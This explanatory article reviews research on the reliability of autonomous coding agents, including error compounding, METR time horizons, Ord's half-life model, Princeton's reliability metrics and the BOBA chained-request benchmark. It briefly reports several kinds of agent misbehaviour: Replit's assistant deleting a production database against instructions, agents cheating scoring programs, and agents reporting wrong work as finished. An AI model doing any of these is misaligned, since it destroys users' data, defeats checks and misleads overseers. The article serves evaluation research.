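# Reliability of autonomous coding agents: how far tests, review and redundancy can replace a more capable model

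## What does reliability mean for a coding agent, and how much does a job require?

A coding agent is a language model that edits, runs and submits code on its own. The model itself only produces text, so the software around it, called a harness, gives it tools, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. Someone describes a job, such as fixing a bug or moving a program to a new database, and the agent works for minutes or hours, then reports that it has finished. Earlier coding assistants suggested a few lines at a time, and a programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion. Agents make a long series of changes without anyone looking at each one, so a small error rate per change can determine whether the end result works.

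Developers can get fewer bad results from a coding agent either by using a more capable model or by keeping the same model and adding ways to catch its mistakes, such as automated tests, a reviewer, or several attempts at the same job. How far these additions can replace a more capable model depends on how much reliability the job needs.

Aircraft and reactor engineers have a standard definition of reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this definition does not yet carry over to AI agents. An agent can reach a correct result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance the tasks people will give it, and the software around it keeps changing. For a coding agent, a task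 is the natural substitute for the stated period, and most of the usual measures are success rates per task.

### One run and many runs

During a run, the agent alternates between acting and reading the results. It might search for a function, open a file, change a line, run the tests, read the error and change the line again. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) calls the whole sequence an episode. The episode ends when the agent declares itself finished or reaches a step limit, and a grading program then scores the files the agent left.

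A step is one unit of work that must succeed for the task to succeed. Researchers count different things as a step (a tool call, an exchange with the model, a minute of the time a human would need), so a per-step error rate from one study rarely applies to another.

Three measures describe success over whole runs: pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks repeatedly. Agent A solves the same eight tasks every time and never solves the other two, while Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task on every attempt.

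| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@3 (at least one of three succeeds) | 80% | 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% |
| pass^3 (all three succeed) | 80% | 0.8³ = 51.2% |

A benchmark that runs each task once cannot distinguish these agents. Agent B looks much better to a user who can recognise a good attempt and discard the others. Agent A is the better choice for a daily job whose output goes straight into use, because its owner can learn which two tasks not to give it.

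Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. Khanal and colleagues cite an older result for OpenAI's GPT-4o on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. On the retail tasks, its pass@1 was 61% and its pass^8 was 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, and 61% if the agent had always solved the same tasks.

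### From steps to tasks

The multiplication that turns 80% into 51% over three runs also operates inside a single run. If a task has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, the task succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). This formula assumes that every step must succeed, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that the agent never repairs an earlier mistake. How closely real agents follow it has to be measured, but it is still the place to start when estimating how reliable an agent must be for a given job.

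Solving the formula for p gives the required success rate per step: p = P^(1/n). A 50% chance of finishing 100 steps requires about 99.3% per step. A 99% chance requires about 99.99%, or one error in 10,000 steps. The table shows the maximum allowable error rates, rounded.

| Steps in the task | 50% chance of success | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 error in 15 steps | 1 in 95 | 1 in 1,000 |
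| 100 | 1 in 145 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,440 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 100,000 |

When errors are rare, the highest error rate per step that still meets a success target P over n steps is close to −ln(P)/n, which is 0.69/n for a 50% target and 0.01/n for a 99% target. A task ten times longer therefore requires an error rate ten times lower, and raising the target from 50% to 99% requires a rate about 69 times lower, whatever the task's length. An agent that finishes 100 steps 99% of the time would have a 50% chance of finishing about 6,900.

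Percentages make the gap between 99.3% and 99.99% look small. The software trainer Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, makes the same point about lower rates. Going from 90% to 99% reliability sounds like a gain of nine points, but it cuts errors tenfold. In Gorman's experience of high-integrity software, each further "nine" is as hard to achieve as the one before. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, their plain-language account of the Princeton work, expect the same of AI agents. Both are informed guesses, as neither piece has data on how hard a further nine is to achieve with a coding agent.

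Gorman also splits the reliability of a step into two parts. C is the chance that the model makes no error, and P is the chance that a check catches an error before it spreads. If catching an error also means fixing it, and checking never does damage, a step comes out right with probability C + (1 − C)P. A model that errs once in 100 steps, with a check that catches nine errors in ten, is then as reliable as an unchecked model that errs once in 1,000. A better model raises C, and tests and reviewers raise P, so in theory either can substitute for the other. Gorman doubts that this holds in practice, and suspects that checks good enough for very long runs would cost more than they bring in and that the best arrangement keeps a human in the loop.

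### What a failure costs

Whether a job needs 50% or 99% reliability depends on how much harm a failure does relative to the value of a success. If a success gains V and a failure loses L, running the agent is worthwhile on average only when its chance of success exceeds L/(L + V). That threshold is 50% when the loss equals the gain and 99% when the loss is 99 times the gain. For a 100-step job, moving from the first threshold to the second lowers the highest tolerable error rate from about one step in 145 to one in 10,000.

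L depends largely on whether anyone notices the failure. If a failed run is obvious and the agent was working in a copy of the project, the loss is the price of another run, and an agent that succeeds half the time needs two runs on average. The loss is larger for a silent miss, where the agent reports wrong work as finished. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews the output before it takes effect, from automation, where the output is the final action. They think this human review is why coding assistants spread so widely despite their imperfect reliability. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

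It also matters whether anyone can undo the damage. Programmers keep their code under version control, which stores every earlier state, so a bad edit is usually easy to reverse, but a deleted production database may be hard to restore. Replit's AI assistant deleted one in 2025 despite instructions forbidding it, a case that Rabanser and colleagues use to show what average scores leave out. They also imagine two file-management agents with the same accuracy, each completing 80% of its tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted shared documents.

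How much reliability a job requires also depends on what people, or the agent itself, will build on the result. A wrong button colour doesn't affect later work, but a wrong assumption about how a program stores dates carries into every later change that touches a date, and each of those changes adds to the work of correcting it.

Older engineering fields write such differences into their rules. Aviation sorts failures into classes from minor to catastrophic and sets a target probability for each. The target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one per billion flight hours. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 ties the permitted probability of a dangerous failure to the severity of its consequences. For AI agents that act alone where the stakes are high, Rabanser and colleagues put the requirement at 99.9% to 99.999%. To meet it on a 100-step task, an agent could make only one error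 in every 100,000 to ten million steps. Most programming jobs are far less demanding, and a throwaway prototype shouldn't be held to the standard of a payment system.

L is hard to estimate. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are benign and a few are catastrophic. A company that averages the damage over its first few hundred runs can easily miss the rare event that accounts for most of the true average. For systems that act on their surroundings, the review also recommends measuring recoverability and governability.

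### Which steps carry the risk

The formula treats all steps alike, but the costs above suggest they differ. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SABER*, using τ-bench and three models from that year: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Thinking. They separated actions that change something, such as cancelling a booking, from actions that only gather information. The first kind made up 14–18% of all steps. For each run, they counted how many more or fewer actions of each kind it had than a successful reference run, then regressed success on the two differences.

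Each mismatch in the number of state-changing actions cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and on whether the tasks concerned an airline or a shop. A mismatch in the information-gathering actions cut them by 1% to 19%, and in three of the six combinations of model and task type the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. For example, if Claude Sonnet 4 had an 80% chance of success on an airline task (odds of four to one), one state-changing mismatch would lower that chance to about 14%, while one information-gathering mismatch would lower it to about 76%.

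Part of this result arises because τ-bench scores a run by comparing the final database with the correct one. An unnecessary cancellation therefore fails the task almost by definition, while an unnecessary search doesn't change the database. The regression also uses only the number of actions, not their content. If an agent reads the wrong policy and then issues a wrong refund, the run is recorded as a failure with no mismatch, even though the error began with the reading.

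Despite these objections, it still makes sense to focus scrutiny on the actions that change state. Cuadron and colleagues built a safeguard, also called SABER, in which a second model restates each of these actions in plain words and asks the user to confirm it. This interrupts roughly one turn in six. The safeguard also reminds the agent of the relevant rules just before it acts and trims old material from its context. With the safeguard, Qwen3-Thinking's score on a corrected version of the airline tasks rose from 58.5% to 78.2%, though another language model played the user.

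The evidence for code is thinner. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, the researchers could apply only the reminders, and the same model's score rose from 42.6% to 45.1%. Coding also blurs the distinction, since most of a coding agent's job is editing files. A more useful line probably runs between changes that version control can reverse and those it cannot, such as deleting live data or publishing a release. An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *SABER* (2026), comes closer to drawing this line. It puts coding agents into project workspaces that keep their state, and judges both the agents' actions and the final state of the workspace. It concludes that refusing unsafe requests is not enough, and that agents must also choose the operation that needs the fewest privileges and keep the project's state intact.

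### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton made the broadest attempt to measure reliability separately from raw success. They defined twelve metrics for four dimensions of reliability taken from safety-critical industries.

| Dimension | What it asks | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the same task come out the same way each time? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; use of resources |
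| Robustness | Does performance hold up when conditions change? | Tool faults; changed data formats and interfaces; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does the agent know when it is likely to fail? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how badly? | Compliance; severity of harm |

The overall score, from 0 to 1, averages the first three dimensions. Safety stays separate because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a high average.

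The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, which has 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files. Each agent did each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steeply while reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

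In the current figures from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy across 15 agents ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The newest models on the tracker include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it does not cover the releases of autumn 2026. A single model's consistency can vary widely between benchmarks. GPT-5.5, for example, scores 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

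These scores are easy to mistake for success rates. The metric for outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, as do five failures, while four successes score 0.36. An agent that always fails, and predicts that it will fail, can therefore look very reliable. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent with 25.7% accuracy has an overall reliability of 0.82, the same as one with 76.2%.

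That starting level may also make the lag look larger than it is. The lowest reliability score on the tracker is already 0.69, which is 0.31 short of a perfect 1. The highest is 0.13 short, so the shortfall shrinks by more than half. The failure rate shrinks by about three quarters, from 83.3% for the least accurate agent to 20.0% for the most accurate. Reliability still lags when measured this way, but by less than in the raw scores. Neither benchmark tests programming, and the researchers used one harness for each, so the size of the lag for coding agents is unknown.

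Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would make all this unnecessary, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. But two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as Agents A and B did.

For someone deciding which finished work to check, the most useful metric is probably discrimination, which measures whether an agent reports higher confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed. Calibration has improved, but it is a different measure. An agent that reports 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong results. A discrimination score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the agents on the Princeton tracker range from 0.54 to 0.75. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate of them, scores 0.57 on GAIA and 0.52 on τ-bench, according to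 Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, so its confidence would be almost no help in finding its silent failures.

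## How fast does success fall as tasks get longer?

Tool calls and exchanges with a model vary too much in size to be a useful unit for comparing task lengths. METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability. For example, an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent usually finishes such tasks several times faster than the person.

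### How METR measures a horizon

To measure a task's length, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Every task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. Where METR has too few successful timings, it uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the suite that METR used for most of 2026, 29% of them with such estimates.

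The agent then attempts every task several times, and reviewers examine suspicious runs for cases where it cheated the scoring program. METR fits a curve to the passes and failures. In a technical note from March 2026, METR gives a logistic formula, which simplifies to

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives exactly one half. Solving it for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

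horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1 and a smaller fraction when β is below 1.

METR's contractors know nothing about a project when they start, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably need less time. A 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

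### The current figures

METR's latest measurements date from 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, says that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth in a year. The week is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline measure.

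In March 2025, the best model METR had measured, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and METR estimated that horizons were doubling every seven months, or slightly more than tripling each year. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that August. Claude Opus 4.5 led at the start of 2026 with about five hours, and Opus 4.6 reached about twelve a few weeks later. Going from 59 minutes to a 40-hour week in 20 months takes about 5.3 doublings, or one every 3.7 months, which agrees well with the reported rate even though METR changed its tasks during that period.

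The growth rate is much better established than the horizon of any one model. METR had warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and a 40-hour working week is two and a half times that. The November update adds much longer tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the times people need to complete them as estimates. The older suite already had this weakness, since METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more when it introduced the suite in January.

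*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. In its March note, METR recalculated the horizon using only tasks it had never made public, and the estimate fell from 12 hours to just over seven. METR suspected that the drop came from the small number of tasks rather than from cheating, since the model had done unusually well on a few public optimisation problems. METR also estimates in the note that 80% of single human timings lie within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

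ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timings were off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which is untested and could change the doubling time as well as the horizons.

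### A constant risk per minute

An agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person a working week is of little use to someone who needs 99% reliability. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate how long a task the agent can complete at that higher rate. He assumed that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need, however far it has already come. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, calls this a constant hazard rate, and radioactive atoms decay in the same way.

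If the hazard rate is λ per minute, the chance of getting through t minutes is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

This is pⁿ again, with a minute of human work as the step. Setting S(t) equal to p gives a horizon of −ln(p)/λ. The 50% horizon is ln(2)/λ, the agent's half-life. Dividing one by the other removes λ:

horizon at p ÷ horizon at 50% = ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The ratio of task length to half-life is 0.322 for 80% success, 0.152 for 90% and 0.0145 for 99%. If GPT-6 Astra has a half-life of 40 hours and follows this model, it would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 13 hours, 90% of those that take six hours and 99% of those that take 35 minutes.

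Under Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

In this model, the 99% horizon is about 70 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which puts it about six doublings behind. At the seven-month doubling time of early 2025, Ord estimated that agents would do tasks of a given length with 99% reliability about four years after they first managed 50%. At 3.6 months per doubling, the wait is about 22 months. Halving the hazard rate by any means would also double the horizon at every success rate.

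Ord drew his curve over METR's published results for six agents. It fitted some agents better than METR's logistic curve and others worse. Comparing the curves by eye, he judged the overall fit about equal, though his has one adjustable number per agent instead of two, and he called for a proper statistical test. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) later fitted both kinds of curve to models' success on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. The two curves gave nearly the same ranking of models and similar 50% horizons.

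### Where the curves disagree

Ord's model and METR's curve are close near 50% success but can differ greatly at high reliability. The table gives each horizon as a fraction of the 50% horizon, for Ord's model and two slopes of METR's curve.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic, β = 1 | Logistic, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| 90% | 1/7 | 1/9 | 1/39 |
| 99% | 1/69 | 1/99 | 1/2,119 |
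| 99.9% | 1/693 | 1/999 | 1/99,800 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the middle column, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Opus 4.6 was closer to the last column, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. For a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the constant-hazard model gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while the logistic curve with β = 0.6 gives about 20 seconds.

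Some of this disagreement comes from how the logistic curve fits very short tasks. It predicts almost certain success on them, but agents occasionally fail at trivial work, and these failures make the fitted curve shallower. To measure the effect, METR replaced every result for Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. This made the curve steeper, which cut the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled the 80% horizon to over two hours, about a quarter of the 50% horizon. Across recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most of these changes move the ratio between the two horizons towards Ord's third.

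METR's data can test predictions at 50% and, less precisely, at 80%. METR does not publish 99% horizons. To estimate them, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and people's times on very short tasks are hard to measure well. It would also need almost all the tasks to be sound. If one task in 50 at a given length is broken, even a perfect agent scores 98% there and appears to fall short of 99%. Nobody has therefore checked whether the 99% horizon is a seventieth of the 50% horizon, as Ord's assumption implies, or the far smaller fraction implied by the logistic curve.

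### Does the risk stay constant?

A hazard rate that falls as a task goes on would change the extrapolation. METR's own logistic curve already contains one. With β = 1, its hazard rate at time t is 1/(h + t), so the risk per minute drops by half between the start of a task and the 50% horizon. The Weibull curve, another standard tool of survival analysis, makes the change in risk explicit:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

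Here s stretches the curve along the time axis. Ord's model is the special case k = 1, and a k below 1 means that the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. With k = 0.5, each of Ord's ratios is squared, so the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is about 1/4,760 of it. Such an agent would succeed more often on very long tasks than Ord's model predicts, but its horizons at high reliability would be much shorter. When METR tested the curves on tasks left out of the fitting, the Weibull predicted about as well as most versions of the logistic. In the last column of the table above, the 80% horizon is also a tenth of the 50% horizon, but the 99% horizon is more than twice as long as the Weibull's.

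A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling hazard rate even if the agent does not make fewer mistakes as it works. The agent tends to fail the hard tasks early, so the tasks it is still working on later are disproportionately easy. This explanation can't be ruled out from METR's results, because METR compares separate tasks of different lengths and does not track risk within a single run.

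Ord raises this possibility for people, whose success declines more slowly than a constant hazard rate would predict. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of about 12 hours. A constant hazard rate would predict 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate with each doubling of task length, when the model requires squaring it, so the discrepancy is larger than the essay reports.) People may be better at noticing and repairing their own earlier mistakes, or the pattern could come from pooling people of different ability. If half the contractors had a half-life of 20 minutes and half had one of ten hours, together they would succeed 47% of the time at an hour and a half and 22% of the time at 12 hours, close to what METR observed, even though no individual's hazard rate fell.

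Repeated runs of the same task give some evidence about why agents fail more often on longer tasks. If the chance of success depended only on task length and each run were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian find that 83% are. Much of the decline with length must then come from longer tasks more often containing something that a particular agent cannot do at all, and less of it from random slips that are equally likely at any minute. The exponential curve can still describe the average success rate over many tasks, but it poorly predicts whether an agent will succeed when it retries a task it has just failed.

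In the same re-analysis, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, question whether a tenfold increase in human time always makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, as METR assumes. Using METR's results for 26 models, they estimated each task's difficulty from how all the models did on it, and let difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve instead of a straight line in the logarithm of time. They found that difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 human minutes and rises roughly as METR assumes outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

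They then predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fitting. Their curves did better than the logistic baseline on all twelve measures, although most of the gain came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Their analysis still shows exponential growth over time. When they rescaled their estimates of each model's ability, without converting them into minutes, they got almost exactly METR's chart, so METR may have been measuring ability well even where its conversion into human time was inaccurate.

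A constant risk of failure per human minute is hard to reconcile with a range where longer tasks are barely more difficult. An agent with a half-life of 15 minutes should succeed on 91% of 2-minute tasks and 25% of 30-minute tasks, but if those tasks are almost equally difficult, its success rates should be close together. A frontier agent's 99% horizon is probably within or below this range, at half an hour or less, so extrapolating down to it from a horizon of many hours means crossing the range where human time is least predictive. Nguyen and Fithian add that there is no particular reason to expect tasks longer than about 30 hours, the maximum in the old suite, to follow the same line.

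### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. Its researchers found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. The November update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that the models designed AI evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful.

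OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, grouped the tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents by the estimated time a person would need. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July in the groups it tracked. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so the success rates include tasks that agents did not finish alone. OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* (2026) in November. Its agents now complete 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

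In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses this November data and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents do in practice. He compares 80% horizons and estimates that, for the models the companies were using, the METR-style horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model on 1 September, he estimates a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest.

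Naam converted the long horizons in this comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than taking them from METR measurements. The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score with no unit of time. The conversion assumes that the relationship between index scores and horizons is the same for the newest models as for earlier models that have both. The 26.7 hours looks too high even by METR's standards. Under a constant hazard rate, it implies a 50% horizon of about 83 hours, twice the one-working-week horizon that METR reported almost three months later. A shallower curve would imply an even longer horizon. The ratios of 33 and 41 are easier to defend. If they are based on the same internal horizons, the corresponding METR-style horizons are between six and seven hours.

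Naam's comparison also treats a minute of work at METR as equivalent to a minute at OpenAI. METR times contractors who have never seen the project, while an OpenAI researcher would be doing familiar work. If the contractor takes three times as long on the same task, correcting for that alone reduces a 33-fold gap to 11-fold.

Some tasks could not have been completed by anyone as given, an objection that Naam lists and answers. METR tries to remove such tasks, but in ordinary work people do ask for things that are impossible or unclear. Suppose 15% of requests are like this and the agent has a constant hazard rate on the rest. To succeed on 80% of all requests, it must succeed on 94% of those that can be done. Its 80% horizon falls by almost three quarters, but its 50% horizon falls by only about a quarter. If 20% of requests are impossible, the agent cannot reach 80% at any task length.

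OpenAI's other figure suggests that something like this is happening. If the hazard rate were constant, 46% success at three hours would imply 80% success at about 50 minutes, roughly four times the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio. If both numbers describe the same pool of work, many short tasks must fail for reasons unrelated to their length. One likely reason is the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. Those two rates would be more useful to a manager choosing which jobs to hand over than a single horizon averaged across them.

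## What happens when an agent builds on a mistake nobody noticed?

The pⁿ formula and Ord's half-life model both assume that a mistake doesn't change the chance that later steps succeed. METR's results can't show whether this is true, because METR scores only the finished task. To test it, researchers need to either score every step of a run or give the agent a series of jobs in the same project and run a test after each one.

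### Errors within one run

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected about 2,500 agent runs. In 2,416 of them, the task was to fix bugs in open-source projects or solve problems in a command-line terminal, and every step in these runs is labeled correct or incorrect. A step consists of the agent's thought, its action and the computer's response. It is incorrect if the agent commits to a decision that was mistaken given the evidence it had at the time and that leads away from any possible solution, so just reading a file can't be an error.

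In the bug-fixing runs, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong step. In the terminal runs, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Errors were therefore 11 to 14 times as frequent after a wrong step.

At the bug-fixing rates, about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, about 25% of 28-step runs (the average length) would contain no errors. Because the errors cluster, the figure is about 43%, or 0.97^28. Calculating pⁿ from an agent's average error rate therefore underestimates both the share of runs that are free of errors and the number of errors in the other runs.

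The 11-to-14 figure doesn't show that one mistake causes the next. Suppose that one run in ten has half its steps wrong, the other nine have 1% wrong, and no step affects any other. An error would then follow an error 43% of the time and follow a correct step 3.6% of the time. This twelvefold difference would come entirely from mixing hard runs with easy ones. Earlier mistakes must cause some of the real effect, since an agent that has misunderstood a bug will keep acting on the misunderstanding, but it is hard to tell how much from step labels alone.

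The labels do show that agents seldom recover. In runs with a first mistake, the agent went on to fail the task 69.5% of the time, and in 38.5% it never acknowledged the mistake. With no error message to prompt it, it caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. Bug-fixing agents did much better. In 76% of cases they didn't notice the mistake while reasoning, yet they still solved the task 72% of the time, compared with 19% for the terminal agents. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because a failing test or an error trace exposes a coding mistake that the agent missed in its reasoning. They call the recovery results directional because the samples are small. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

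An agent's record of its own run could also cause errors, since the model rereads its earlier output each time it acts. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They asked models to keep a running total, supplied the plan and all the numbers, and altered the history to contain more or fewer wrong answers. Models made more mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers, and larger models were just as susceptible. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not show the effect. Today's coding agents reason this way, so errors in their conversation history probably matter less than errors in the code.

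### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied mistakes in the code itself. Their benchmark, from Amazon, contains 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request reproduces a change the developers made, along with the tests they wrote for it. A language model turned those tests into a written specification without seeing the developers' code, and three models from different companies had to accept the wording. The researchers kept a chain only if the developers' own code passed every test at all 20 steps.

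The agent receives one specification at a time, in a fresh conversation, and works on the code as it stood after the previous one. It doesn't know that the specifications form a chain. When it submits, a separate grader runs the tests for this specification and all the earlier ones. The agent never sees the tests or their results, and it receives the next specification whether or not its work was correct. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, attempted every chain eight times.

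The benchmark produces several success rates that are easy to confuse.

| What is scored | What counts as success | Result across ten models |
|---|---|---|
| A request taken singly | The request's tests pass | About 95% on average |
| A request within a chain | Its tests pass, and no earlier work is broken | 66–84% |
| A whole chain | After request 20, every hidden test passes | 39–67%, average 51% |
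| A whole chain, strictly | Every request passed when submitted, and nothing ever broke | 28–56%, average just under 40% |

Cuadron and Gupta do not explain how they arrived at 95%. The figure is close to 94.5%, the ten models' average on single requests that start from the developers' own code.

Most of the drop from 95% to 66–84% comes from old failures that the agent has not repaired. Across all the models' first attempts, 73% of requests left everything working. Another 18% added no new failure but left an earlier one in place, and only about 9% introduced a new failure. A score of 73% therefore understates how often an agent gets its new work right.

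### Why compounding gives 40% and not 51%

The strict measure is whether a chain has ever had a failure, so only the first failure matters, and the chance of having none should be pⁿ. Here n is 20 and p is 1 − h, where h is the chance that a chain with no failures so far will fail at the next request.

For Claude Opus 5.5, h is about 2.8%. The formula predicts that 56.8% of its chains stay unbroken, and 55.7% did on the first attempt. For Claude Opus 4.8, h is about 6%, and the formula predicts 28.7%, compared with 27.5% observed. The fit is close for a formula with one parameter, which overestimates the unbroken share by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points across all ten models.

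The 51% figure also counts chains that broke and later recovered. About 61% of first attempts broke at some request, and roughly a fifth of those had every test passing again by the end, which adds 12 or 13 points to the strict rate. The formula can't account for these recoveries because it has no term for repair.

The benchmark's main contrast, between completing 95% of single requests and 51% of whole chains, is weaker evidence that mistakes spread than it looks. If twenty independent requests each had a 95% chance of success, all twenty would succeed only 36% of the time. The 51% completion rate is higher than that, so the contrast would exist even if mistakes never spread. The evidence that they do spread comes from the controlled comparisons.

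The chains also offer rare evidence of how risk changes during a continuing job. For every model, the chance of a first failure was at least as high in the last five requests as in the first five. GPT-6 Astra's rose from 3.3% to 6.7% per request, while Claude Fable 5's barely changed. Even where the average stays flat, the risk within a given chain may be rising, because the chains still unbroken at request 16 are probably the easier ones.

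In 44% of first failures, the agent caused a regression, meaning that a test which passed before the change failed after it. The agent usually broke its own earlier work, typically from about three requests before. In the other 56%, it got only the new request wrong.

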